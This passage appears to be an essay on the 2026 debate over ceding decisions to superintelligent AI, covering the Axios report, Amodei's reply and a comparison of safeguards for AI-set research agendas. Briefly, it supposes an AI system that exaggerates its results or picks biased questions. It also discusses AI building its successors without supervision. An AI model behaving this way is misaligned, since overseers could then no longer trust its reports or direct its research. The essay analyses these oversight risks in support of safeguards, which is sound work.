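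Others think people can stay in charge. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who didn't want AI to rule humanity but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

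Ball has a good point, because people who believe an outcome is inevitable will do less to prevent it. But showing that human control is possible doesn't show that it is likely. Christiano's percentages are one expert's judgement about an event with no precedent, so they are worth taking seriously only as rough estimates.

### The dispute over ceding decisions

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She relied on people familiar with internal discussions and on Amodei's past remarks, such as his February comment about life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide will lead to deaths.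 Mills also reported that Amodei wanted people to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions, and that Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

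Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if that made decisions less efficient. According to Castro, Amodei thought the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including letting it develop its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

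Mills reports that Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since OpenAI also builds systems that carry out research with little direction. But his critics also have reason to press him, because his remark about AI principal investigators, though worded as a prediction, describes machines directing people rather than just completing tasks.

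Setting a research agenda falls between his two categories, completing a task and governing. Letting AI choose a drug company's next cancer drug is close to having it complete a task, while letting it decide how much a government spends on cancer, ageing and weapons is close to having it govern, even if officials sign the budget. The cases in between are harder to classify, because thousands of small choices about which experiment to run next could add up to a policy that nobody voted for.

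### Safeguards for research agendas

No single safeguard deals with all three kinds of control.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on agendas | Projects that people can see are dangerous or pointless | People may approve what they don't understand |
| Disclosure | Hidden or neglected lines of research | Companies and agencies can withhold the details that matter |
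| Independent replication | False or exaggerated results | It can't reveal questions that nobody asked |
| Staged publication | Methods that others could misuse | Rivals may make the same discovery |
| Slower pace | Decisions that need more time | It needs cooperation between competitors |

People would soon fall behind if they had to approve every study. At its later pace, FARS could write about 3,500 papers a year. Spending two hours on each proposal would take one person 7,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. People would do better to set broad directions and budgets, and to examine closely only the projects whose results could be most dangerous.

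Disclosure would help them do that. A company could publish how it divides computing power among fields without revealing its methods, and a government could report how many projects it had stopped. Neither happened in the cryptography episode until reporters found out about the pause. Some facts would have to stay confidential, but an outside body could see them, as METR did at Anthropic. Readers then had to take much of METR's assessment on trust, however.

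Replication works best when results are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could test the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The attack on AES was a subtle improvement in speed, which is harder to confirm, even with a proof in Lean. Replication could catch an AI system that exaggerated its results, but not one that chose biased questions and answered them correctly.

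Under staged publication, researchers announce that a danger exists, give defenders time to act, and release the method later. Anthropic and OpenAI have completed only the first stage and gave no date for the rest. Until outsiders can see the method, they have to trust the two companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are. Rivals can also learn from even a bare announcement that there is something to find. Staged publication is still probably the best of these safeguards for a discovery with a known fix, because the delay can end when enough people have adopted the fix.

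A slower pace would give every other safeguard more time to work, but it is the hardest to arrange. In September the industry was divided over calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be right if companies judged their own evidence, but it is a little harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safety could stop a company if someone independent judged the evidence.

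As a more immediate step, Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.
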